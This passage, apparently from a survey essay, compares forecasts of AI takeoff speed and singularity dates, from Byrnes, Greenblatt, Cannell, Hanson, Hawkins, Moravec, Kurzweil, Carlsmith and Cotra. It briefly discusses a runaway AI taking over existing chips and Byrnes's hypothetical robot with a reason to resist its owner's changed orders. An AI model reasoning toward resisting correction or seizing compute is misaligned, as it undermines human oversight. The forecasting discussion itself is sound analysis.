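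Christiano's view of takeoff suggests a further objection. If speed, size and copying are easy sources of ability, developers will use them early to make up for a system's other weaknesses. Progress will then depend on whatever is hardest to improve, and will be gradual. Byrnes replies that he can't think of a weakness that would let a system do impressive work but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments. If developers did get stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would become much easier to use once somebody understood the brain in outline.

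### Ryan Greenblatt's case for a slower takeoff

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote the longest reply to *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first versions of a brain-like algorithm to be inefficient, and he expects making them efficient to take time. They might already beat people at some tasks but need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. He thinks somebody will use a large computing cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

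He also doubts that a simple core algorithm would be quick to develop. He says thirty pages would be enough to explain most of how modern language models work, yet researchers needed many years to develop them. Developers also would not have to copy the brain's way of learning exactly. They could combine it with imitation on a huge scale, or attach it to existing language models, so that the new method first appeared as an improvement to the old one.

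Greenblatt then used the AlphaZero analogy to argue against a sudden jump. Go and chess programs took years to pass through the human range, and for much of that time programmers relied on imitation and human rules of thumb. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. But comparing moments within a single run can overstate the speed of progress. He estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more computation.

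Whether that would slow anything down depends on Byrnes's claim about hardware. If ten H100s can train a human-level system, 300 times as many would be 3,000, far fewer than large AI companies already own. If the first human-level system needs most of a company's chips, multiplying them by 300 could take many years. So the two men disagree about speed largely because they disagree about how much computation the first working version will need.

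Byrnes answered the point about imitation with a thought experiment in which a module in a woman's brain makes her repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same situation. He thinks she would learn less as a result. In his version of the Go story, language models correspond to the older Go programs, which came fairly close to good human players, and brain-like AGI corresponds to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, on this comparison, language models would automate a substantial share of human work before the new method arrived. The world would then be much less unprepared for brain-like AGI.

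Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably combines many separate improvements, because evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. If there were 20, engineers might find a few, get a weak or very expensive AGI, and then need years to find the rest. A further commenter objected that engineers who copy a finished design needn't follow the order in which it developed. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. Byrnes answered that a system with parts missing would not pass his threshold for being impressive. This protects his claim partly by definition, but he would still be wrong if an incomplete system did useful work that language models couldn't.

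Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version of the scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has powerful AI. Byrnes allows up to two years, so the 3% isn't Greenblatt's estimate for Byrnes's central forecast. Greenblatt expects takeoff to last six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade, and the lower end of that range overlaps with Byrnes's.

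### What the history of language models shows

During this exchange Byrnes asked what the improvements in language-model algorithms had consisted of. If developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computation, a brain-like system would probably improve gradually too. He published his answer in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026), and his July 2026 note refers readers to it.

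He drew heavily from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which examined an estimate that better algorithms had made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency was lost. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Byrnes attributed most of the rest to two changes that help more as models grow: the switch to transformers, and a correction in 2022 to how developers set up large training runs. As companies built bigger models, these changes improved efficiency more, even without new inventions.

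He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, amount to a factor of less than 10. As a check, he looked at nanochat, a small program that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat costs $73, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. He suggests that the drop might be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data.

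He concludes from this that AI developers tend to quickly approach the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. He associates this idea with Christiano, but uses it to support a sudden takeoff. He argues that if a new kind of AI also approaches its limit quickly, little time will pass between a version that barely works and a very good one. He thinks the case is even stronger for brain-like AGI, because it wouldn't depend on training data and would be cheap enough for researchers to run many experiments.

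Estimates of recent progress vary widely, however. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The usual estimate for earlier years is a factor of about 3. MIRI's estimate and Byrnes's factor of 10 can both be right, because MIRI includes the later stages of training, while Byrnes counts only changes to the core algorithm. He agrees that better data makes training more efficient but says he doesn't know by how much. If developers are still finding gains as large as MIRI's estimate, though, they aren't yet near a ceiling. Byrnes doesn't consider the history of language models strong evidence either way, and he notes that he has never trained one.

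### What he conceded in 2026, and what he kept

By early 2026, programmers were handing whole tasks to AI agents built on language models, and an interviewer asked Byrnes whether this had changed his mind. He said he supposed the models were more powerful than he would have predicted if forced to guess. He accepted users' reports about the coding agents, though he hadn't installed one himself. He had no firm opinion on how language models would affect jobs in the next few years.

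He also regrets using the word "plateau" in his prediction about language models. Chess programs haven't plateaued, he said, since they keep getting better at chess, but that doesn't bring them any closer to running the world. He still stands by the prediction itself, which is that language models may go on improving at many things but will always remain worse than people at some important ones.

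Byrnes thinks language models can't keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas for years. Over thousands of years, people invented language, mathematics and the modern economy with no outside teacher. He doubts that millions of language models, sealed in a box for as long with a virtual world to explore, would do anything similar. They can work with a new idea while it is in the text they are processing, but the amount of text they can process at once is limited, and most of what they know is in weights that stay fixed after training.

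An obvious remedy is to keep retraining the model on its own conclusions. Byrnes expects this to work a little at first and then fail, because the model would also learn its own mistakes and build more on them. Others have suggested that a million copies could gather experience, check it against the world and pass it on to the next model, much as each human generation teaches the next.

He doesn't think reward-based training has changed much either. He cited a paper in which the model before this training, given a thousand attempts at a problem, usually found the answer that the reward-trained model gave on its first try. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, far less than a model learns from text. Byrnes was cautious about this evidence because researchers outside the leading companies may not know those companies' best methods.

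Byrnes also still expects brain-like AI to go from near-obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two, with or without self-improvement. He offered one prediction that can be tested without brain-like AI. He guesses that if he spent a year inventing a complicated and unusual programming language and put none of it online, he would still be better at using it than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

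## Brain-based views that expect gradual change, copied minds or no singularity

Other people who base their forecasts on the brain don't expect the sudden jump that Byrnes describes. One is Jacob Cannell, whose idea of a fast artificial cortex supplied much of the argument for a singularity. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023), he argues that a very fast takeoff is possible but unlikely. He is responding to a scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI goes from one person's ability to a whole civilisation's within days or hours.

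### Cannell on what a sudden jump would need

Cannell's case depends on Pareto efficiency. A design is Pareto efficient if nobody can improve one of its qualities without making another worse. A heavier car protects its passengers better, for example, but uses more fuel. Early designs in any field usually have faults that engineers can fix without making anything else worse, but these run out as the field matures. Cannell points to video games, where programmers needed only a few years to get the most out of each new generation of hardware, and where no amount of skill will make a modern game engine run on an Atari 2600.

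He thinks the brain is close to the best trade-off between energy, size and speed. Neural networks have been evolving for half a billion years, and similar solutions have appeared in distant branches of the animal kingdom. AI researchers have since rediscovered the same solutions, so he doubts that anyone will suddenly find a radically better one.

He breaks intelligence, I, into factors to show where a jump would have to come from:

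I = (I per FLOP) × (FLOP per joule) × (joules available)

A second version uses money instead of energy, and the lower of the two results sets the limit. Better software raises the intelligence per FLOP, and better chips raise the FLOP per joule. For an AI to become a million times more capable, the product of these factors would have to grow a million-fold. New chips take months or years to arrive, so a jump within days would have to come from better software or from taking over existing chips.

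### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions back across their membranes before they can fire again. He saw no reason to expect that evolution had done much better with the brain's software.

Cannell rounds the gap to a million and calculates what closing it would require. If the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations per second on 10 watts, each operation uses 10^-13 joules. A machine a million times more efficient would have 10^-19 joules for each. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit, known as the Landauer limit, is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, so the machine would have enough for about 30 erasures per operation under ideal conditions. But a synaptic operation involves reading a stored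 value, doing arithmetic with it and writing a value back, and reliable circuits need far more than the minimum energy. Cannell concludes that no ordinary computer could reach that efficiency.

A reversible computer, which avoids erasing information, might be far more energy-efficient than the brain. Such machines are still hypothetical, and Cannell expects them to be very large, sensitive to noise or dependent on exotic materials. He agrees with Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky meant only that the brain is far from the limit for reversible computers. But that gap alone doesn't make the brain inefficient, and it wouldn't help an AI running on today's chips.

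Yudkowsky also argued that a chip can perform a billion steps one after another in a second, while a neuron can perform only about 100. Some tasks take far fewer operations when done in sequence, so he reasoned that a skilled designer should need fewer operations than the brain does. Cannell replied that a modern chip has almost 100 billion transistors, and a program that takes one step at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. The AI systems that have come closest to human abilities run on highly parallel chips, as one would expect if he is right.

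Critics answered that a brain could be excellent by biological standards and still be easy to beat, because evolution worked under limits that engineers don't face. It had to build the brain from living cells, run it on the energy the body could spare and fit it through the birth canal. One critic suggested making the hardware smaller, which shortens the wires and saves energy, and cooling it with liquid nitrogen. Cannell objected that halving the radius of such a machine cuts its surface area to a quarter but its heat output only to half at best, so it becomes harder to cool. The critic had calculated that heat also escapes more easily over the shorter distance, which would cancel the problem, but wasn't sure this would work in practice.

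Even if nobody ever improves on the brain's efficiency, a large data centre could power a million machines that match it, so neither side's figures settle how powerful AI could become. Cannell accepts that technology will eventually go well beyond the brain, but says he only needs to show that an AI couldn't do so quickly with hardware available in the near future.

### How much computation a human-level mind needs

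Cannell estimates the computation needed to train a human-level AI from the computation in a human upbringing. The brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations per second, and 32 years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^23 operations. Only a small part of the brain's network is active at a time, but graphics chips work best when they process everything at once, so Cannell multiplies by 100 to get the equivalent on those chips, 10^25. Because chips and brains also differ in how fast they can reach their memory, he gives a range of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

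Cannell's estimate of training compute is 50 to 5,000 times the upper limit that follows from Byrnes's guess. Ten H100 chips would finish Byrnes's training run in about three weeks, but they would need at least three years, and possibly three centuries, to finish Cannell's.

Cannell then asks how quickly an AI could improve itself by redesigning its learning algorithm and training a successor. He estimated in 2023 that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second. He also assumed that each new level of ability would take ten times more computation than the last. If an AI somehow controlled a million chips and used them perfectly, training its successors would take this long:

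| Training a human-level AI takes | One level higher | Two levels higher | Three levels higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.8 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 12 days | 3.8 months | 3.2 years |

The real times would probably be longer. Cannell guessed that only about 10% of the chips were available to rent, and that renting all of them would cost over $1 million an hour. The chips are also spread around the world, and he expected training one model across so many sites to be 10 to 100 times less effective without a much better method. He wrote that such a breakthrough would make a sudden takeoff more likely, as would a bigger rental market, faster progress in chips and evidence that human-level AI needs only 10^24 FLOP.

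AI companies have bought many more chips since 2023, and every tenfold increase in the stock cuts the times in the table to a tenth. Cannell foresaw this growth, but thought it would also give the rest of the world more capable AI, which a runaway system would have to outdo. The table also assumes that the AI improves only by using more computation. If it finds an algorithm that needs a thousandth as much, the times fall to a thousandth.

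### Could software improve quickly?

Cannell answers that ability depends mostly on the computation used in training. In 2022 he had compared brains and AI systems on this measure. By his estimates, a honey bee's brain performs about 10^17 operations in its lifetime, a cat's 2 × 10^21, a raven's 2 × 10^22 and a person's 10^25. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 3 × 10^23. The order roughly matches how intelligent these systems seem, and he thinks hundreds more examples would fit too. But he picked the examples himself, and few people could say whether GPT-3 is more intelligent than a raven. The pattern also covers only existing designs, so it can't rule out a better one.

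Cannell admits that his argument about software is "softer and less quantitative" than his argument about hardware. Critics concentrated on this weakness. One pointed out that culture can change what a brain learns but not its size, wiring plan or reward system, whereas engineers could change all three, for example by giving a machine three times as many cortical columns. Another said that Cannell's reasoning would also have ruled out the rise of humans, because if animal brains are efficient too, people should not have been able to get so far ahead of chimpanzees.

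Cannell believes that people advanced so far because language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. He thinks that change can happen only once, and that AI has already benefited from it by training on human writing. His account explains why a slightly larger ape brain made such a difference, but it's less clear why nothing comparable could happen again, since AI systems could share what they learn much faster than people can by talking.

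A commenter asked why an AI couldn't improve in whatever way Einstein's brain differed from the average, since Einstein needed no extra computation. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability. He said that about 100 billion people have lived and that he sees no sign that any of them was ten times as able as von Neumann.

He also interprets AlphaZero differently from Byrnes. The program trained on 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it didn't learn more efficiently than people do. Go is also simple enough for a small, fast network to master, and most of a brain's capacity would go unused. In the real world, he expects larger networks to keep doing better. A critic replied that AI had also beaten the best players at Dota 2, a much more complicated video game, and asked how complicated a task has to be before brains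 perform as well as AI.

Cannell's arguments are strongest against a takeoff that lasts days. In the discussion, one commenter described a company that builds an AI researcher as good as its own staff, makes many copies and sets them to work on the next version. Cannell agreed with most of this, but doubted that a few large training runs would be enough. Another commenter expected such a process to improve AI between 10-fold and 1,000-fold in 6 to 12 months. That would still be a sudden takeoff by the two-year standard, and Byrnes's forecast allows that much time.

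Cannell expects a singularity in the sense of accelerating change. In 2023 he said he expected mostly smooth but "crazy transformative" progress towards a singularity in about 2048, roughly as in the economist David Roodman's model of long-run growth. In 2022 he put the chance of AGI by 2032 at about 75%. The 2032 and 2048 dates together imply a takeoff of about 16 years.

### Robin Hanson's economy of copied minds

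In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers what would happen if whole brain emulation arrived before engineers understood how the cortex learns. Nobody could redesign the emulations, which he calls "ems", so they would keep their human personalities and abilities. Cannell credits Hanson and the roboticist Hans Moravec with predicting smooth progress towards brain-like AGI as computing power grows.

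Growth speeds up in Hanson's scenario because factories can produce workers. Companies today can build machines much faster than the population grows, but each extra machine adds less output when there are too few people to use them. With ems, the supply of labour grows as fast as the supply of computers. Hanson expects the economy to double within weeks or months, whereas the world economy now takes about 15 years to double. An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

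He doesn't expect one system to dominate. Employers would make many copies of the few hundred most productive people, and competition between the copies would push wages down to about the cost of running a copy. Rival firms and cities would trade with each other, so innovations in one place would also benefit the others. In Sandberg's terms, this change is global rather than local.

Hanson thinks the age of em might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it. A typical em would think about a thousand times faster than a person, so to the ems this would feel like a thousand years or more. The world would change beyond recognition even though no single em was much cleverer than the person it came from. Cannell and Hanson therefore differ sharply on speed, but neither expects a single machine to get far ahead of everyone else.

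Hanson's scenario depends on which technology arrives first. If another kind of AI can do the same work more cheaply before anyone can emulate a brain, companies will have little reason to make ems.

Jeff Hawkins is a neuroscientist who co-founded Palm, an early maker of handheld computers, and the research company Numenta. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins*, he said brain emulation wouldn't happen within a hundred years, partly because engineers would have to reproduce the whole body as well. He also thinks people wouldn't want it, since the original person would still die. This objection matters to people who hope to live for ever, but not to the employers Hanson describes, who only want the copies as workers.

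### Jeff Hawkins: intelligence without an explosion

Hawkins is much more optimistic about machines that learn as the cortex does. He guessed in about 2020 that researchers would work out its principles within 20 years. In his theory, the cortex contains about 150,000 columns that each learn their own models of objects and then vote on what the person is perceiving. He expects machines built on these principles to affect the world at least as much as computers have. But he rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, and his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021) includes a chapter on the existential risks that people associate with intelligent machines.

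One reason is that knowledge takes time to acquire. Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and thinks people learn mainly by moving around and interacting with things. To learn the layout of a new house, a person has to walk through the rooms and open the doors. A machine would likewise have to test its ideas against the world, so its knowledge could grow only as fast as it could run experiments.

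The need for slow experiments is a good reason to expect slower progress in medicine, biology and much of engineering. It matters less in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check many of its ideas by computation alone. AI research also consists largely of experiments on computers, which a company can speed up by buying more computers. Hawkins admits that people can also learn from books, and a machine could start with everything people have written down. Slow experiments would therefore limit an explosion in some fields without preventing one in others.

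In notes also titled *A Thousand Brains*, an anonymous reader attributes two bolder claims to the book. These are that no machine can outdo people in every field, because people can do too many different things, and that superhuman intelligence is impossible, because knowledge of the world keeps changing and expanding. The reader objects that a machine that learns much faster than people wouldn't need to bother with trivial skills. Hawkins said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that an intelligent machine could be "much, much smarter than me", so he evidently accepts that machines could surpass people in many ways.

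Hawkins's other reason is that a machine modelled on the cortex alone would, he believes, have no desire to survive, because that desire comes from evolution and from older parts of the brain. He compares the machine to a map, which can help someone reach a destination but doesn't want to go anywhere. The machine's designers would have to add goals and safeguards, just as engineers program a car to brake before a collision. He worries much more about things that copy themselves, such as engineered viruses, but doubts that anyone in the next century will build a factory that can make more factories from raw materials.

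He told Fridman that a machine wouldn't change its basic design by itself, just as a computer can't add a register, a small storage unit, to its own processor. But an AI could write a better learning program without changing its hardware, or design a new chip for people to manufacture.

### Replies to Hawkins

Byrnes accepts much of Hawkins's account of the cortex, including the separation of intelligence from motivation. But he replies that a useful machine needs motives, and that nobody knows how to install the right ones reliably. Suppose a robot cares only about fetching coffee, and its owner asks for tea instead. The robot can foresee that the new order would stop it from fetching the coffee, so it has a reason not to listen, even though nobody built in a wish to resist its owner.

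A robot with a broader goal, such as doing whatever its owner wants, might avoid this problem, but Byrnes sees a difficulty with the part of the machine that would judge its plans. If that part is simple enough for people to write, it won't understand the plans, and if it is intelligent, it needs motives of its own. He also notes that Hawkins explains in his book how the cortex can thwart the "old brain". If people can override the drives that evolution gave them, Byrnes sees no reason to assume that machines will always follow the drives that engineers give them.

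Byrnes also doubts that engineers could build a very capable machine by copying the cortex and leaving out rewards. He once hoped that such a system could serve as a safe tool, but came to think that people need rewards even to learn how to think. He thinks rewards help them learn to break hard problems into parts, for instance, and to abandon ideas that lead nowhere.

The neuroscientist and podcaster Sam Harris raised a different objection with Hawkins in *The Future of Intelligence*, a July 2021 episode of his podcast. According to the newsletter *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers wouldn't understand what was happening inside them, and that this would create countless ways to run into serious danger by accident. Hawkins agreed that there were risks, but not that they threatened human existence, and said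 that people who feared this misunderstood intelligence. He later told Fridman that Harris was relying on intuition, whereas Hawkins understood the mechanism he planned to build. Fridman replied that engineers had also understood how Twitter's recommendation algorithm worked, but not how it would affect society once millions of people used it.

Byrnes and Harris give reasons to think cortex-like machines could be dangerous, but their replies do not address the claim that experiments are slow. An intelligence explosion also does not require machines that want one. A company could direct machines with no ambitions of their own to keep designing better machines for as long as this was profitable.

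Cannell disputes a premise of the argument for a sudden singularity, that better software could bring enormous gains on existing hardware. Hanson thinks minds could multiply before engineers understand the cortex, and he doesn't expect any one mind to outgrow the rest. Hawkins agrees that engineers can build a machine that learns like the cortex, but denies that speeding up its thinking would speed up its gains in knowledge by as much.

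## Dates drawn from computing trends and growth curves

Cannell's date for the singularity, about 2048, is close to that of an economic growth model, and he bases his expectations for AGI partly on the brain's computing power. Forecasters have used both methods for decades. One estimates when computers will match the brain's computing power. The other fits a curve to long-run growth and estimates when growth would become explosive. "Singularity" here mostly means accelerating change. Neither method tests whether brain-like AI would bring a singularity.

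### From the retina to a year

The first method is easiest to follow in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec started with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that it makes about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

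The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his estimate of the necessary computing power, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he saw no reason to spend that much on imitating one person. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Extending the trend, he expected sufficiently powerful machines at that price in the 2020s.

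The predicted date depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose $1,000 bought 10^8 instructions per second in 1998. Reaching 10^14 would take a million-fold improvement, or about 20 doublings. At one doubling a year the date is 2018, at 18 months it is 2028, and at two years it is 2038. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only three to seven years.

Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of the power Moravec attributed to a brain, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction and an estimate ten times higher or lower could have passed the same test.

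His forecasts changed a good deal over the years, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004):

| Time of forecast | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, with funding on the scale of the Apollo programme | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
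| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The dates moved later partly because he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, and partly because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a giant machine. The hardware forecast in the second row was very good. By 1998 the best supercomputers could perform a few trillion operations per second, as he had expected, but nobody had a machine with human intelligence.

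### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil applied the same method more ambitiously, to the exponential fall in the price of computation, which he derives from his law of accelerating returns. According to his early figures in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, computing speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. He expects the trend to outlast the transistor because it began before transistors existed.

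Moravec supported this expectation with an example from the chip industry. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers warned that circuits could not shrink much further, but other researchers already had solutions in their laboratories, which companies developed when they needed them. This is a good reason to distrust any particular claim that progress is over, though it doesn't guarantee that another solution will be ready next time.

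Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, gives about 2023 as the year when $1,000 would buy that much computing power. He had already predicted in 1999 that by 2029 a machine would pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The two dates leave about six years for the software to catch up with the hardware.

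AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the longer calculation behind Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045. In this calculation, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends $10^12 a year on computers, so it adds 10^26 calculations per second of capacity every year. Kurzweil gives the same figure for the whole human race, which he counts as ten billion brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second. The same annual spending would then add 10^35, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. This matches the prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

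Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his choice of threshold, the point at which new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. The curve does not change that year, and he could have chosen the early 2030s, when new computers would already match them.

The calculation also requires very fast progress. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 takes 30 doublings, which would have to come every five or six months to fit into about 14 years. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil wrote that computing power per dollar was doubling about every 16 months. At that pace, 30 doublings would take 40 years and end in the early 2070s. The doubling time has also lengthened from the one year he gave in the late 1990s, but the argument for 2045 requires it to shorten.

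In 2024 Kurzweil nevertheless reaffirmed both dates, 2029 and 2045, and said that the world was on schedule. By then he was describing the singularity as a merger in which people expand their intelligence millions of times by connecting their brains to computers. That is an easier target, since a million-fold gain takes 20 doublings, or about 27 years at his current rate, which would put it in 2050 if counted from 2023. But the starting point has also slipped, since an H100 chip cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2023 and performed at most about 10^15 operations per second.

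Other writers reached similar dates by the same method. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with hardware trends and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century.

### How much computation does a brain perform?

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, made a much more careful estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), after consulting more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to a method that starts from the brain's parts. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross the brain's synapses each second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

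He trusted Moravec's method less, because the rest of the brain may work differently from the retina. It is also unclear how much computation a retina requires, and some newer models of its cells give higher figures. Physical limits on how much a brain could compute with the energy it uses also suggested that the true requirement was unlikely to be far above his range.

Carlsmith estimated how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough, and he gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. A well-designed program might need far less computation than a brain uses. A real computer would also need enough memory and fast enough access to it, which his figures leave out.

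In 2015, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that Kurzweil was relying on outdated neuroscience and treated neurons as much simpler than they are. A neuron's branches, called dendrites, can produce their own electrical spikes, so Dettmers compared a single neuron to a small neural network. He estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 operations per second, and he expected no singularity this century.

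The higher estimate can't support that conclusion by itself. It is 100,000 times Kurzweil's, a gap of about 17 doublings, which would take only 22 years at 16 months each. Kurzweil had made the same point in 2000, saying that even a billion-fold error about the brain would delay his forecast by only 26 years. Dettmers's conclusion also depends on hardware progress slowing sharply, which he expected. An AI may not need to reproduce all the activity he counted, either. Much of what happens in a neuron may keep the cell alive, or carry out a computation that a program could do more simply.

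All these figures are for running a mind, and training one takes much more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. For a brain, the closest equivalent to training is growing up, which takes roughly 10^9 seconds, or 32 years.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computation, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, probably the largest known run of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table treats the different kinds of operation as roughly equal:

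| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations in 32 years | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | 10^22 | 50,000 times as much |
| Moravec | 10^14 | 10^23 | 5,000 times as much |
| Carlsmith, best guess | 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 10^25 | 50 times as much |
| Carlsmith, high end | 10^17 | 10^26 | 5 times as much |
| Dettmers | 10^21 | 10^30 | One two-thousandth |

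Cannell's estimate for training a human-level AI, 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, also falls below Grok 4's total. The leading companies rarely publish their training totals, so estimates for 2026 are less certain. If the largest training runs kept growing four- or fivefold a year, as they had for about a decade, they would reach about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, still 500 times less than Dettmers's figure.

By all but one of these estimates, developers have already spent more computation on a single AI system than a brain uses while growing up. GPT-4's training passed Kurzweil's figure in 2022. People disagree about whether today's systems count as AGI. Those who think they don't must conclude either that current training methods use computation less efficiently than a brain does, or that these methods lack something that more computation can't supply.

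### Cotra's training-based model

Ajeya Cotra included the first possibility in a 2020 forecast, made while she worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. She forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that makes the world economy grow by about 20% to 30% a year. Growth at that rate, roughly ten times the usual, would count as a singularity in the sense of accelerating change.

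She considered several possible training requirements instead of assuming that AI learns as efficiently as a child. The lowest was about 10^24 FLOP, the computation in a human upbringing, and the highest was about 10^41, her estimate for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. She put most of her probability between these extremes, on networks about as powerful as a brain that learn from far more data than a person sees. She then projected how fast computation would get cheaper, how much algorithms would improve and how much companies would be willing to spend. For each year, the model gives the probability that somebody can afford the necessary training.

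In 2020 she estimated a 50% chance by about 2050 and about 80% by 2100. Two years later she moved the 50% date to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate much of AI research would be enough, and that such an AI might be easier to train.

Her two extremes differ by a factor of 10^17, so the date depends mostly on how she divides her probability between them. Grok 4's training used 500 times the lower figure but still fell more than 14 powers of ten short of the upper one, so it rules out very little of her range. The estimate based on a human upbringing alone would have put transformative AI before 2025, while the one based on repeating evolution would put it far in the future, if ever.

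### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky attacked this whole way of forecasting in 2021, including the forecasts of Moravec and Cotra. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. A developer with the right algorithm might need far less computation than a brain performs, while one without it might fail even with far more.

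Moravec knew that software mattered, but he thought computing power determined how fast AI progressed. John McCarthy, his adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed a few great theoretical discoveries. Moravec replied that AI researchers had been limited for decades to computers that ran about a million operations per second. When they got machines a hundred times faster in the 1990s, robots began to drive long distances.

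Hanson questioned this view in an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998). He asked whether progress depended on a typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one available to anybody. If the typical researcher's computer set the pace, he suggested, the field could speed up greatly by firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers.

The later history of neural networks gives Moravec some support. Kurzweil recalls that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, told him in 1964 that adding more layers would overcome its weaknesses. The idea succeeded only in the 2010s. Kurzweil estimates that the computing power a dollar could buy grew 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. Researchers could have had the right idea in the 1960s and still failed for lack of hardware.

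Cheap computation raises the chance of success by letting researchers try more ideas and by making some workable ideas affordable for the first time, but Yudkowsky is right that it doesn't determine the year. Even the date when a computer matches a brain's computing power isn't a reliable earliest or latest date for brain-like AI. Byrnes believes that brain-like AI would need less computation than developers already use, and that they lack only the algorithm. If so, the hardware has long been sufficient, and chip prices are no longer useful for predicting when brain-like AI will arrive.

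### Why some curves reach infinity

The second method needs no estimate of the brain. It starts from the observation that population and the economy have at times grown faster the larger they became. Sandberg's growth equation describes this pattern. With x for the growing quantity, a for g and 1 + e for φ, it becomes

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

where a is a positive constant and e measures how much growth speeds up with size. If e is zero, the solution is x = x₀·exp(a·t), where x₀ is the starting value. This is exponential growth. It becomes enormous but has a finite value at every date.

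If e is greater than zero, dividing both sides by x^(1+e) and integrating gives

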